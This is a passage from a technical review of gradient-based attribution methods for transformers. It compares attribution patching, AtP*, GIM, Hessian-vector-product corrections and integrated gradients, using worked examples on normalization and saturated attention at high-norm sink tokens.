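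### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

If normalization were the main cause of error in attribution patching, estimates should improve in a model without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-2 Small, a text-only model, in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They made each LayerNorm linear by dividing by a fixed average instead of the token's own standard deviation. They changed one layer at a time and fine-tuned the model in between. A control model received the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorm.

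Baroni and colleagues used 480 prompts like Nanda's sentences about John and Mary, and patched the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching has a reputation for failing. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all token positions and subtracted the total for the model without LayerNorm from the total for the control, so a positive difference would mean that removing LayerNorm helped. The average difference across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so there was no improvement. They concluded that the errors probably come from other nonlinear parts of the transformer.

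Zhang and Wang also attribute most of the error to sources other than LayerNorm, which they treat as approximately linear "in its operating regime". That is reasonable for the attention heads and neurons they patched, whose changes are usually small relative to the whole residual stream. Their analysis assumes a smooth path between the original and the replacement. They note that normalization is smooth only away from inputs with zero variance, and zeroing a whole hidden vector produces such an input.

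A different test by Baroni and colleagues shows that normalization alone can cause large errors. They estimated each attention head's direct contribution to GPT-2 Small's output using the final LayerNorm's original denominator. They compared this with the exact effect, which they found by removing the head's output and recomputing the denominator. The average error was 49% of the average effect in the original model and 58% in the control, but zero in the model without LayerNorm. These figures don't measure the gradient's own error, because the estimate holds the denominator fixed while the gradient differentiates it.

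The attribution-patching result is good evidence about ordinary positions in one small model on one task, but it provides very little evidence about sinks. The paired prompts differ in the order of their names, so both start with the same word unless a prompt begins with one of those names. The first token in a causal model attends only to itself, so when both prompts start with the same word, its hidden vector is identical in both runs at every layer. Replacing that vector changes nothing, and the estimated and exact effects are both zero. The test would therefore not measure how accurate the estimate is at the first token, which has the highest norm.

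Removing LayerNorm also removed the first token's high norm. Baroni and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 Medium, where the first token's norm grew from about 500 to 3,600 in models with LayerNorm but stayed between roughly 300 and 500 in the version without it. The share of heads in which the first token attracted at least 30% of the attention fell less, from 55.3% to 45.3%. Even if the prompts had changed the first token, comparing these models would have combined the effect of linear normalization with the effect of the token's ordinary norm.

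A more direct test would keep the pretrained model and replace a high-norm token x with an ordinary one, x + δ, in the input to a single block. The exact change in the normalized vector, Norm(x + δ) − Norm(x), takes almost no computation. Multiplying this change by the gradient ĝ at the normalized vector gives an estimate that has no normalization error but still treats everything after normalization as linear. If this estimate is much closer to the exact effect than the usual one, normalization was the main source of error. If both are equally wrong, the error comes from the attention weights or later layers.

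## What does saturated attention do to the estimate?

The softmax, which follows normalization in each attention block, is a second source of error. If a sink holds almost all of a head's attention, the gradient-based estimate of the effect of changing the sink's score is very small, even though a large enough drop in that score would move nearly all of that attention to other tokens.

### The slope of the softmax

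Take one head and one attending token. Let s be the sink's score and Z the sum of the exponentiated scores of all the other tokens. The sink's weight is

α = exp(s) / (exp(s) + Z)

If only s changes, the quotient rule gives

dα/ds = exp(s) · Z / (exp(s) + Z)² = α(1 − α)

This slope peaks at 0.25, where the weight is one half, and vanishes at both ends.

A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches has 197 tokens for a 224 × 224 image, counting [CLS]. Suppose the sink has a score of 10 and the other 196 tokens have a score of 0. The sink's weight is then 22,026/22,222, or 0.991. Lowering its score to 0 gives every token a weight of 0.005, so the sink's weight changes by −0.986. The slope at the original score is 0.991 × 0.009 = 0.0087, and multiplying it by −10 gives an estimate of −0.087, about one-eleventh of the actual change.

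Taking the gradient at a score of 0 also gives a poor estimate. The slope there is 0.005, so the estimated gain from raising the score to 10 is 0.05. The true gain is 0.986, about 20 times as large.

With saturated attention, the estimate is too small at both expansion points, so comparing the two may not reveal the error. With normalization it would, because one estimate was too small and the other too large. The two slopes predict changes of −0.087 and −0.05 from removing the sink. These are within a factor of two of each other, but each accounts for less than 10% of the actual change.

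The gradient can also exaggerate the effect on a token that receives little attention. If a head gives a sink 3.67% of its attention, the average for decoder sinks in TinyLLaVA-3B, and the sink's score falls by 10, the gradient predicts a change of −0.35. The weight can't fall below zero, so the true change is −0.037. Visual sinks often receive modest attention, so saturation may inflate the estimate for them.

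### What reaches the head's output

The change in the sink's weight matters only through its effect on the head's output, o = αv + (1 − α)u, where v is again the sink's value vector and u the weighted average of the other tokens' values. Changing only the sink's score leaves u the same, because the other weights keep their proportions. The derivative is therefore

do/ds = α(1 − α)(v − u)

If v is close to zero, as at many sinks, the sink adds almost nothing to the output. But lowering its score in the example raises the combined weight of the other tokens from 0.009 to 0.995, so removing the sink changes the output mainly by increasing what those tokens contribute. The output grows from 0.009u to 0.995u, while the gradient predicts 0.096u.

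An attribution to the sink's weight that holds the other weights fixed misses this effect. An estimate has to include how all the other weights change when the sink's score changes.

### Recomputing the attention weights

The softmax takes little computation, so there is no need to approximate it. *AtP* proposes AtP*, which recalculates the attention weights exactly for a changed query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation that follows.

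For a query, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the replacement input and store the queries.
2. Run it on the original input and store the keys, the attention weights and the gradient of the output score with respect to each weight.
3. Combine the replacement query with the original keys, and apply the softmax to get new weights.
4. Multiply the change in each weight by its gradient and add up the products.

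A key takes more work because it affects the weights of every token that attends to it. Recalculating all those weights for every key would take a number of operations proportional to the cube of the sequence length. The method avoids this by using the fact that the other weights keep their proportions. Let gₖ be the gradient with respect to the weight on token k, and let ḡ = Σₖ αₖgₖ. If the score of token j changes by Δs and its weight changes from αⱼ to αⱼ′, the two estimates for one attending token are

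ordinary gradient: αⱼ Δs (gⱼ − ḡ)

recomputed softmax: (αⱼ′ − αⱼ)/(1 − αⱼ) · (gⱼ − ḡ)

The estimate for the key is the sum over all attending tokens. If gⱼ in the example is 0 for the sink and 1 for every other token, the ordinary gradient gives 0.087, while recomputing the softmax gives 0.986, the exact change in the head's output. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes.

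Unlike the ordinary gradient, it also works for blocking a token with renormalization, because the new attention weights are finite and easy to calculate.

Kramár and colleagues tested the method on text-only Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia-12B, they compared the true and estimated ranks of attention components on a prompt to name a city's country. Ordinary attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low, often when replacing them changed an attention weight a lot. Recomputing the softmax removed most of these false negatives.

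The experiment measured ranks rather than the size of the estimates, because the estimates were meant for choosing which components to test exactly. It also left the strongest sink unchanged, since both prompts in each pair began with the beginning-of-sequence token, whose key is the same in both runs of a causal model. A changed query could still move attention away from that token, so the tests include some of the relevant saturation, but they don't show the effect of replacing the sink itself.

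Measurements by Zhang and Wang support the general idea of starting the approximation after a nonlinear step. In Pythia-410M, the median error of ordinary attribution patching was 35.2% for feed-forward neurons patched just before their activation function and 4.3% for neurons patched just after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the corresponding errors were 35.4% and 6.2%.

The correction covers only the softmax that directly follows the changed query or key. Replacing a sink's whole hidden vector changes its keys in every head of the next attention block, and usually in many later blocks too. A researcher could recalculate the next block's normalization and attention exactly, but would still be approximating the rest of the network. *AtP* recommends ordinary activation patching for large components such as whole layers.

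### Effects that cancel

Like saturation, cancellation can cause a false negative. A component can affect the output directly and also indirectly, through later layers that push the output the other way. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −9.9, and the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

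The second correction in AtP*, GradDrop, disrupts this cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then sums the absolute values of the L estimates and divides by L − 1.

In a model with 24 layers, suppose the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Blocking that later layer gives an estimate of 10. Blocking the layer that contains the component gives 0, and blocking each of the other 22 gives 0.1. The combined score is 12.2/23 = 0.53, which is still below the true effect but much less likely to be missed. The score has no sign, so it is better for ranking components than for predicting the direction of an effect.

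GradDrop needs L extra backward passes, or about half as many if the implementation reuses intermediate results. On Pythia-12B, it greatly improved the ranks of the three worst false negatives among feed-forward neurons. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which fits the cancellation explanation. The third had no direct effect. The benefit shrank when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another.

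The estimate may be too high at a massive activation that a late block normally erases, because the gradient leaves out that block's response. GradDrop can't correct this, since blocking other routes doesn't restore the missing response.

### When several tokens can replace each other

When one sink can take over another's role, that is an example of attention self-repair, a term Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) use in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. In their example, three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Removing either of the first two tokens shifts its attention to the other, and the output stays at 1. Removing both shifts the attention to the third token, and the output falls to 0.

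The gradient of the output score M with respect to the attention score of token j explains why the method gives no warning:

∂M/∂sⱼ = αⱼ Σₖ αₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Tokens with similar values have similar gradients g, so the differences between those gradients are nearly zero, and any tokens with different values contribute little to the sum if their weights αₖ are tiny. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient approaches zero as the weight outside the group of similar tokens approaches zero.

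Here the gradient correctly estimates the effect of removing each token separately, which it does not do at a single dominant sink. Activation patching one token at a time gives the same result. Neither method captures the effect of removing the tokens together.

Visual and text sinks could form such a group because both tend to have small value vectors. Suppose a head gives a visual sink and a text sink 0.45 of its attention each and the ordinary tokens 0.10. If both sinks have zero value vectors, the output is 0.10u. Removing either sink alone raises it to 0.18u, while removing both raises it to u. The joint effect is 0.90u, more than five times the sum of the separate effects. This would fit an observation in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where attention shifted to text sinks after researchers removed the visual sinks.

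Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they tested on text-only models. The average ranged from 65 to 1,200 cases per input across models and datasets, and these counts also depend on the thresholds they chose. They looked only at heads containing one of the top 1% of attention weights, ranked by the weight times its gradient. When a sink has a near-zero value vector, the gradient with respect to its attention weight is also near zero, so they would tend to miss the sinks discussed here.

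### A flatter softmax in the backward pass

The proposed remedy, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes only the backward pass. At each softmax, it divides the scores by a temperature of 2 and computes the derivative from the resulting flatter weights. This gives more weight to tokens outside the dominant group, and because their values differ from the group's, the gradient doesn't vanish.

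The flatter softmax reveals effects that the ordinary gradient largely misses, but it doesn't measure their size reliably. Suppose two tokens each have a score of 10 and a value of 1, and a third has a score and value of 0. Lowering both high scores to 0 reduces the output by 0.333. Adding the two ordinary gradient estimates gives a reduction of only 0.0002. Putting the flatter weights into the derivative formula gives 0.033, which is about 150 times larger but still ten times too small. For the single sink among 196 tokens, the same substitution gives a change of −2.45 in the sink's weight, when the true change is −0.986.

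GIM also freezes the normalization denominator and halves the gradient at products such as query times key. Halving avoids counting a change twice when both factors depend on the same activation. If an activation of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180. Setting the activation to zero removes all 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360, which halving corrects. However, when another token attends to the sink, replacing the sink changes its key but not the other token's query in that layer. The gradient through the key already gives the correct 180, so halving it would give 90.

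Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a benchmark for finding the connections responsible for a behaviour, using four text-only models with 120 million to 8 billion parameters. The benchmark keeps a growing share of a model's connections, replaces the others with their values from a different input, and measures how much of the model's performance remains. A score of 1 means the selected connections matched the full model on average. Scores can exceed 1 because removing connections that push the model toward the wrong answer can improve performance. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 0.93 for attribution patching applied to connections and 1.56 for a version using integrated gradients. On a second measure, which scores how closely performance matches the full model's, GIM was only about as good as integrated gradients.

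In tests of GIM's attributions to input tokens, the flatter softmax contributed less than the other changes. One test removed the highest-scoring tokens first and measured how far the model's output dropped. Across six datasets with the text-only model Gemma-2-2B, the average drop was 0.56 for the full method, 0.54 without the flatter softmax, 0.44 without frozen normalization and 0.21 without the halving. GIM's overall success is therefore weak evidence that its treatment of attention solves the problem at sinks.

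### Why a later test found GIM worse

Zhang and Wang compared gradient estimates with the exact effects of patching one attention head's output at a time. GIM was significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. The table shows five of these combinations, all from text-only models. The error is averaged over the five heads with the largest exact effects and expressed as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

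| Model and task | Attribution patching | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, identifying a name | 18.1% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, identifying a name | 14.8% | 24.8% |
| Pythia-410M, factual questions | 68.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual questions | 53.2% | 71.4% |
| GPT-2, comparing years | 44.1% | 41.4% |

GIM was also worse at finding the most important heads in 17 of 18 comparisons. On factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 24.4% of the top five heads, compared with 46.2% for attribution patching.

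The two papers test attribution scores against different effects. If two heads or tokens can replace each other, patching one has little effect, so an accurate score for that intervention is close to zero. GIM is designed to raise such scores to reflect the joint effect, which Zhang and Wang's test counts as an error. The benchmark that Edin and colleagues used removes many connections at once, which favours a method that accounts for backups. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the joint effect is the right target only if the intervention would change several interacting scores, and that GIM assumes this is always the case.

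GIM did worse in this test, but how much worse is less certain. In a smaller comparison by Zhang and Wang, with 20 prompts on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error on attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, and AtP* reduced it to 2.9%. That comparison appears to cover all heads instead of only the five most important ones. The AtP* result comes from a reimplementation whose description differs from the original method. Recomputing attention for a changed query or key could not have caused AtP*'s improvement, because the researchers patched the heads' outputs, which come after the softmax.

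### Matching the correction to the sink

For a single dominant sink, the exact softmax calculation from AtP* is better than GIM because it handles the saturated weight without changing the quantity being estimated. GIM was designed for a group of interchangeable sinks, but AtP*'s calculation can also handle a known group. A researcher would change all the group's attention scores together, apply the softmax once, and multiply each weight's change by its gradient. In the example with one visual and one text sink, this gives the full joint effect of 0.90u on the head's output.

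That approach requires knowing which tokens belong to the group. For a multimodal decoder, a reasonable first group would be the visual sinks, the beginning-of-sequence token and any other text sinks in the same head. The evidence for both corrections comes from text-only models, so their accuracy at visual sinks has not been measured. A useful test would remove each sink separately and then the whole group, because a method can predict the separate effects correctly and still miss the joint effect.

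## How does the error grow with the size of the intervention, and do higher-order corrections work?

Recomputing the exact softmax corrects only one nonlinear step, but a change to a sink also passes through normalization, feed-forward blocks and the later layers. A more general correction measures how the gradient changes as the activation moves, and adds a term for this to the estimate. In text-only language models, this greatly reduces the error for many attention heads. It helps much less when a token loses nearly all its norm, because most of the effect then arises near the end of the change, far from the point where the correction measures the gradient.

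### The error formula

Suppose that the intervention happens gradually, along a straight line from the original activation a to its replacement a + δ. The output score along this line is

m(t) = M(a + tδ)

where t runs from 0 to 1. The slope at the start, m′(0), is ∇M(a) · δ, the attribution-patching estimate Δ̂. The second derivative at the start is m″(0) = δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the coordinates of a. Taylor's theorem gives the error of the estimate:

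E = Δ − Δ̂ = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) m″(t) dt = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

If the curvature stayed at its initial value, the term ½ δᵀHδ would be the whole error. The remainder Φ reflects how the curvature changes along the way. Zhang and Wang assume that the Hessian changes by no more than L₃ per unit of distance from a. Then m″(t) differs from m″(0) by at most L₃t‖δ‖³, and because the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6,

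|Φ| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6

For small changes, doubling δ therefore roughly quadruples the error of the ordinary estimate. Adding the second-order term leaves only the cubic remainder, whose bound grows eightfold when δ doubles.

To test the bound, Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ from the Hessian at three points along each path. The bound held for 82% of combinations of attention head and prompt in GPT-2 Small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It can fail because three points may miss the place where the curvature changes fastest.

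### Computing the correction

For a hidden vector with 4,096 coordinates, H has almost 17 million entries, but the correction doesn't require the whole matrix. A first backward pass computes the gradient. The program then multiplies the gradient by δ to get a single number and differentiates that number with respect to a. The result is Hδ, a Hessian-vector product (HVP). Multiplying it by δ again and halving the result gives the correction:

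Δ̂_HVP = Δ̂ + ½ δᵀHδ

When the change is too large for one correction, multi-step HVP divides it into K equal steps and computes a new gradient and curvature at the start of each:

Δ̂_K = Σₖ [∇M(aₖ) · δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ/(2K²)], where aₖ = a + kδ/K and k runs from 0 to K − 1

Each step is K times shorter, so the bound on its remainder is K³ times smaller. The K remainders add up to at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²). If this bound describes the actual error, using five steps leaves 1/25 of the error from using one.

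Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning. Their reliability score is

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

which is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. A score far below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means that the correction is as large as the estimate itself. The score tracks the true relative error only if the cubic remainder is small compared with the quadratic term.

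The full procedure, "screen, flag, fix", estimates every component's effect with attribution patching, flags components whose score exceeds a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3, and corrects only those. On the name task in GPT-2, Zhang and Wang report that a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component with 28% of the compute.

This saving is hard to reconcile with the definition of the score, because calculating R requires δᵀHδ, which already gives the one-step correction. Flagging can save computation if the components are selected using an approximation of R that is faster to compute, or if they are corrected using a more computationally intensive method, such as multi-step HVP or activation patching.

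### Results in language models

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on their five families of text-only models (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Gemma and Llama). For the name task (indirect-object identification), they swapped the names in a sentence. For the other tasks, they replaced the sentence's third token with a random one. The table uses the same error measure as the earlier comparison with GIM, and its last column is for integrated gradients with ten steps.

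| Model and task | Attribution patching | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, identifying a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| GPT-2, identifying a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, identifying a name | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-410M, identifying a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual questions | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
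| Llama-3.1-8B, factual questions | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task, but more than doubled it for Pythia-410M on the name task. Zhang and Wang explain that the single quadratic step overshot because the changes were too large. Adding a third-order term also failed, but taking several shorter steps reduced the error to below its original level.

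But on factual questions, most of the error remained. This is puzzling because both multi-step HVP and integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. For Pythia-410M on the name task, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. Either the path bends too sharply for 35 evenly spaced points to capture, or the measured and estimated interventions differ in some way. Zhang and Wang don't explain the remaining error, so the 1/K² formula alone isn't enough to predict how accurate a correction will be in practice.

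A one-step correction partly fixed attribution patching's estimate for one head in GPT-2. The head's exact effect on the name task was 0.765, which ranked seventh among 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The procedure flagged the head because its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Zhang and Wang note that attribution patching tends to underestimate heads whose original activation has a large norm, because replacing that activation makes a large change.

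A more accurate estimate of the effect isn't always more helpful in a search for important components. Nanda observed that attribution patching often flags backup heads in GPT-2, even though other changes cancel their effect when the activation is fully replaced. With an accurate correction, the method would no longer flag these heads. The same applies to sinks that can replace each other.

### Curvature comes from the rest of the network

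A correction that needs less compute would use only the curvature of the component itself, such as the second derivative of a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang compared this with the curvature of the final score in three model families. The final score's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the component's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

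This explains why the correction helps more at some points in the network than at others. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction reduced the median error for feed-forward neurons from 35.2% to 11.7% when the intervention came just before the activation function, but only from 4.3% to 4.0% when it came just after. For entire residual-stream vectors, where Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable, the median error fell from 45.4% to 13.6% in Pythia-410M and from 42.1% to 14.2% in GPT-2 Small.

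The residual-stream results are encouraging for ordinary tokens but provide little evidence about sinks, because replacing the third token leaves the first token's hidden vector unchanged. Zhang and Wang also tested zero ablation and found large improvements in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, but they zeroed attention-head outputs, not the hidden vectors of high-norm tokens.

### How well the score finds bad estimates

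Zhang and Wang used the score to find estimates with a relative error above 50% among 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The area under the ROC curve was 0.70, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect detection. With a threshold of 0.3, the procedure flagged 40% of the components and found 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged components had bad estimates.

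Accuracy was much higher, above 0.97 in every model tested, when the quarter of components with the smallest changes or the quarter with the smallest effects were left out. This is encouraging for large interventions, but "large" here means large among the heads and neurons tested. We can't infer from this how the score behaves when a hidden vector loses 99% of its length.

### A hundredfold drop in norm

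The two-coordinate example from the discussion of normalization makes it possible to check this by hand. The figures that follow are an illustration, not a measurement on a model. The vector starts at x = (100, 1), the first coordinate changes, and the output of interest is the second coordinate after RMSNorm. If the first coordinate is u, this output and its derivatives are

f(u) = √2/√(u² + 1)

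f′(u) = −√2 u/(u² + 1)^(3/2)

f″(u) = √2 (2u² − 1)/(u² + 1)^(5/2)

For the change from u = 100 to u = 1, the ordinary estimate was 0.0140. The second derivative at u = 100 is 0.00000283, so the second-order term is ½ × 0.00000283 × 99² = 0.0139. Together they give 0.0279, but the true change is 0.986. The next table shows results for smaller changes from the same starting point.

| New first coordinate | True change | Gradient estimate | With second-order term | Reliability score |
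|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.000143 | 0.000141 | 0.000143 | 0.01 |
| 90 | 0.00157 | 0.00141 | 0.00156 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.0141 | 0.0071 | 0.0106 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.127 | 0.0127 | 0.0242 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.986 | 0.0140 | 0.0279 | 0.99 |

The quadratic law works well as long as the vector keeps most of its length. The correction removes 90% of the error when the coordinate falls to 90, but only 50% when it falls to 50 and about 1% when it falls to 1.

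While u is large, f(u) is close to √2/u, which makes the pattern easy to explain. If the intervention removes a fraction s of the coordinate, the change in the output is approximately

(√2/u)(s + s² + s³ + …)

The gradient gives the first term of the series and the HVP gives the second. For s = 0.1, the terms shrink quickly, so two are enough. For s = 0.99, each term is almost as large as the one before it, and the series for the exact function needs more than 40 terms to reach half of the true change.

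The reliability score in this example is the ratio of the second term to the first, which is s. It is 0.99 for the full change, so the procedure would flag the estimate, but the correction would not repair it. The score also does not show how bad the estimate is. Between the last two rows, it rises only from 0.90 to 0.99, while the true error rises from 9 to 69 times the estimate.

The bound on the remainder is correct but too loose to be useful here. The smallest L₃ that satisfies Zhang and Wang's assumption along this path is 0.0029, which gives a bound of about 470. The actual remainder is 0.958, and the output can't change by more than 1.414.

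In the reverse direction, from (1, 1) to (100, 1), the corrected estimate is much worse than the ordinary one, which was −49.5. The second derivative at the starting point is 0.25, so the second-order term is

½ × 0.25 × 99² = 1,225.1

The corrected estimate is therefore about +1,176, but the true change is −0.986, so the sign is now wrong as well as the size. The reliability score of 24.75 is a clear sign that the estimate can't be trusted, but adding further terms would only make it less accurate.

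In general, the Taylor series for RMSNorm converges only if the change is shorter than the original vector (ignoring the small constant ε in the denominator). Replacing an ordinary token with a sink always violates this condition when the sink is more than twice as long as the token. Replacing a sink with an ordinary token is borderline, because the change is about as long as the sink. The quadratic law therefore holds only when the change is small relative to the norm of the original vector.

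Multi-step HVP converges to the right answer, but slowly. For the change from (100, 1) to (1, 1), five equal steps give 0.17, ten give 0.32 and a hundred give 0.94. Going from ten steps to a hundred reduces the error about 14 times, rather than the 100 times expected from the 1/K² formula. That rate holds only when each step is short compared with the vector at the end of the path, which has length 1.41.

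Even when the norm falls by only a factor of ten, as in the largest DINOv2 model, the correction is inadequate. For the change from (10, 1) to (1, 1), the ordinary estimate is 0.13, the corrected estimate is 0.24 and the true change is 0.86.

These calculations apply to normalization at a high-norm token and shouldn't be generalized to every error in a transformer. Baroni and colleagues showed this for ordinary tokens by testing GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm.

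### Saturated attention responds better to several steps

The same corrections do better on the softmax. In the earlier example, where a sink's attention score falls from 10 to 0, the gradient predicted a change of −0.087 in its attention weight, but the true change is −0.986. Adding the second-order term gives −0.517, just over half of the true change. Five HVP steps give −0.998, an error of about 1%.

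The two cases differ in where along the path the output changes. The sink's weight falls mostly between scores of 8 and 3, roughly the middle half of the path, so five evenly spaced steps sample this region well. With normalization, the output barely changes until the vector is nearly as short as its replacement.

The reliability score doesn't predict whether a few steps will correct the estimate either. It is 4.9 for the softmax, where a few steps are enough, and 0.99 for normalization, where they aren't. A high score shows that a single straight-line estimate is inadequate, but not how many steps a better estimate needs.

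Replacing a sink's whole hidden vector involves both problems. Calculating the new normalized vector exactly and starting the expansion there may leave a change smooth enough for multi-step HVP, but nobody has tested this combination on sinks.

### Integrated gradients along the path

Integrated gradients does not use a Taylor series. It integrates the gradient along the straight line from the original activation to its replacement, and by completeness its scores add up to the exact effect Δ. In practice, implementations approximate the integral using gradients at a limited number of points, so the accuracy depends on whether those points cover the part of the path where the output changes.

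In the two-coordinate example, 88% of the change from (100, 1) to (1, 1) occurs in the last tenth of the path, where the first coordinate falls from 10.9 to 1. More than a third of the change occurs in the last hundredth. Ten equal steps that use the gradient at the start of each step sample the last tenth only at its first point, and they estimate the total change as 0.19. Using the gradient at the end of each step gives 5.14, because the steep slope at the last point is applied to a whole tenth of the path.

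More steps help, but a hundred steps still give only 0.76 when the gradient is taken at the start of each step. Bringing the error below 1% takes about 2,500 steps. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a standard error bound for this kind of calculation, which falls as 1/m for m steps. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that the bound falls as 1/m² when the gradient is taken in the middle of each step. It reports a relative error of 0.4% with five steps on one smooth function from a simulation. Both bounds depend on how sharply the gradient changes, so a step count that is large enough for a smooth path can be too small at a sink.

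Spacing the steps unevenly makes better use of the same computation. Suppose each step multiplies the first coordinate by the same factor. With ten steps, the factor is 0.63, and the coordinate takes the values 100, 63, 40, 25, 16, 10, 6.3, 4.0, 2.5, 1.6 and 1. The steps are long at first, where little changes, and short near the end. The table compares these estimates with those from equal steps. The true change is 0.986.

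| Method | Equal steps | Equal ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ten gradients at the start of each step | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients, ten gradients in the middle of each step | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Multi-step HVP, five steps | 0.17 | 0.74 |

With equal ratios and midpoints, ten gradients bring the error below 3%. Respacing the points doesn't change what the method estimates, because the exact integral along a fixed path is the same however a program moves along it (*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*). *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) notes that later variants of the method replace the original straight line with curved paths. A curved path gives the same total but can divide it differently among the coordinates.

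The evidence on uneven spacing in real models is less favourable. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) introduced a variant of integrated gradients for images, with an algorithm that concentrates steps where the classifier's output changes. The algorithm had only a minor effect on ordinary integrated gradients. But those paths ran through pixel values, not through the hidden vector of a high-norm token, where normalization puts the bend in a predictable place.

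The bend comes even later for the sink with 4,096 coordinates and a length of about 2,000. If its replacement is a perpendicular vector of length 12.8, half of the 90-degree turn happens in the last 0.6% of the path, which a hundred equal steps would barely sample. A researcher can find this region without running the model by calculating the vector's length along the path, and can then choose steps over which the length falls by a constant factor.

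Zero ablation of the whole vector is an extreme case, because RMSNorm returns almost the same vector as its input shrinks, until the input is small enough for ε to matter. With ε = 0.00001, the sink's normalized vector loses only 0.5% of its length over the first 99.9% of the path to zero. Every derivative along this path is practically zero at the start, so no finite number of Taylor terms would be useful. Even 1,000 equal steps of integrated gradients would miss most of the change that passes through normalization.

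Some researchers already vary the number of steps by case. In an analysis of a language model, *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five. One can decide when to stop adding steps by comparing the sum of the scores with the difference between the outputs at the two ends of the path. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between these two values equals the numerical error of the total. A small gap doesn't guarantee that each score is accurate, because errors in different coordinates can cancel.

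### When correcting costs more than measuring

The difference between the outputs at the two ends of the integration path is the exact effect of the intervention, and activation patching measures it with one additional forward pass. A researcher who only wants the total effect of replacing one sink therefore has no reason to approximate it with ten forward and ten backward passes. Integrated gradients is still useful for dividing that effect among the token's coordinates.

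The HVP is worthwhile if one calculation can serve many components. Zhang and Wang describe an implementation that computes Hδ for all components together and then reads off each component's part. But component i's part is Σⱼ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, which includes its interactions with all the other changed components, while the correction for changing component i alone is δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ. If a replacement image changes every visual token, the shared calculation would mix a sink's own curvature with its interactions with the other tokens. The isolated corrections require a separate HVP for each component.

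The cost of doing so appears in a later comparison by Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They estimated the effects of all 14,336 feed-forward neurons in a layer of the text-only model Gemma-2-9B, and measured the total error relative to the total size of the exact effects. On the name task, attribution patching had an error of 1.47% and took 0.3 seconds per layer. The derivative-based methods then corrected the 256 neurons with the largest estimates:

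| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| HVP, one step | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| HVP, five steps | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 1.31% | 147.1 |
| Exact measurement of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Exact measurement of every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

Most of the remaining error probably came from the neurons that the corrections left alone, so the small improvements don't mean that the corrections were inaccurate. Integrated gradients had the same error with four points as with eight, which suggests that its estimates for the selected neurons had converged. But exact measurement reduced the error slightly more in a fraction of the time, and five-step HVP on 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336.

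On Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that one Hessian-vector product (HVP) took about as long as 15 exact measurements. They ran the measurements in batches of 16 and the HVPs one at a time, so a better implementation might narrow the gap. For a few known sink tokens, activation patching is simpler because it measures each effect exactly with one forward pass, however nonlinear the model's response is.

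## Do conservative relevance rules recover the true effect?

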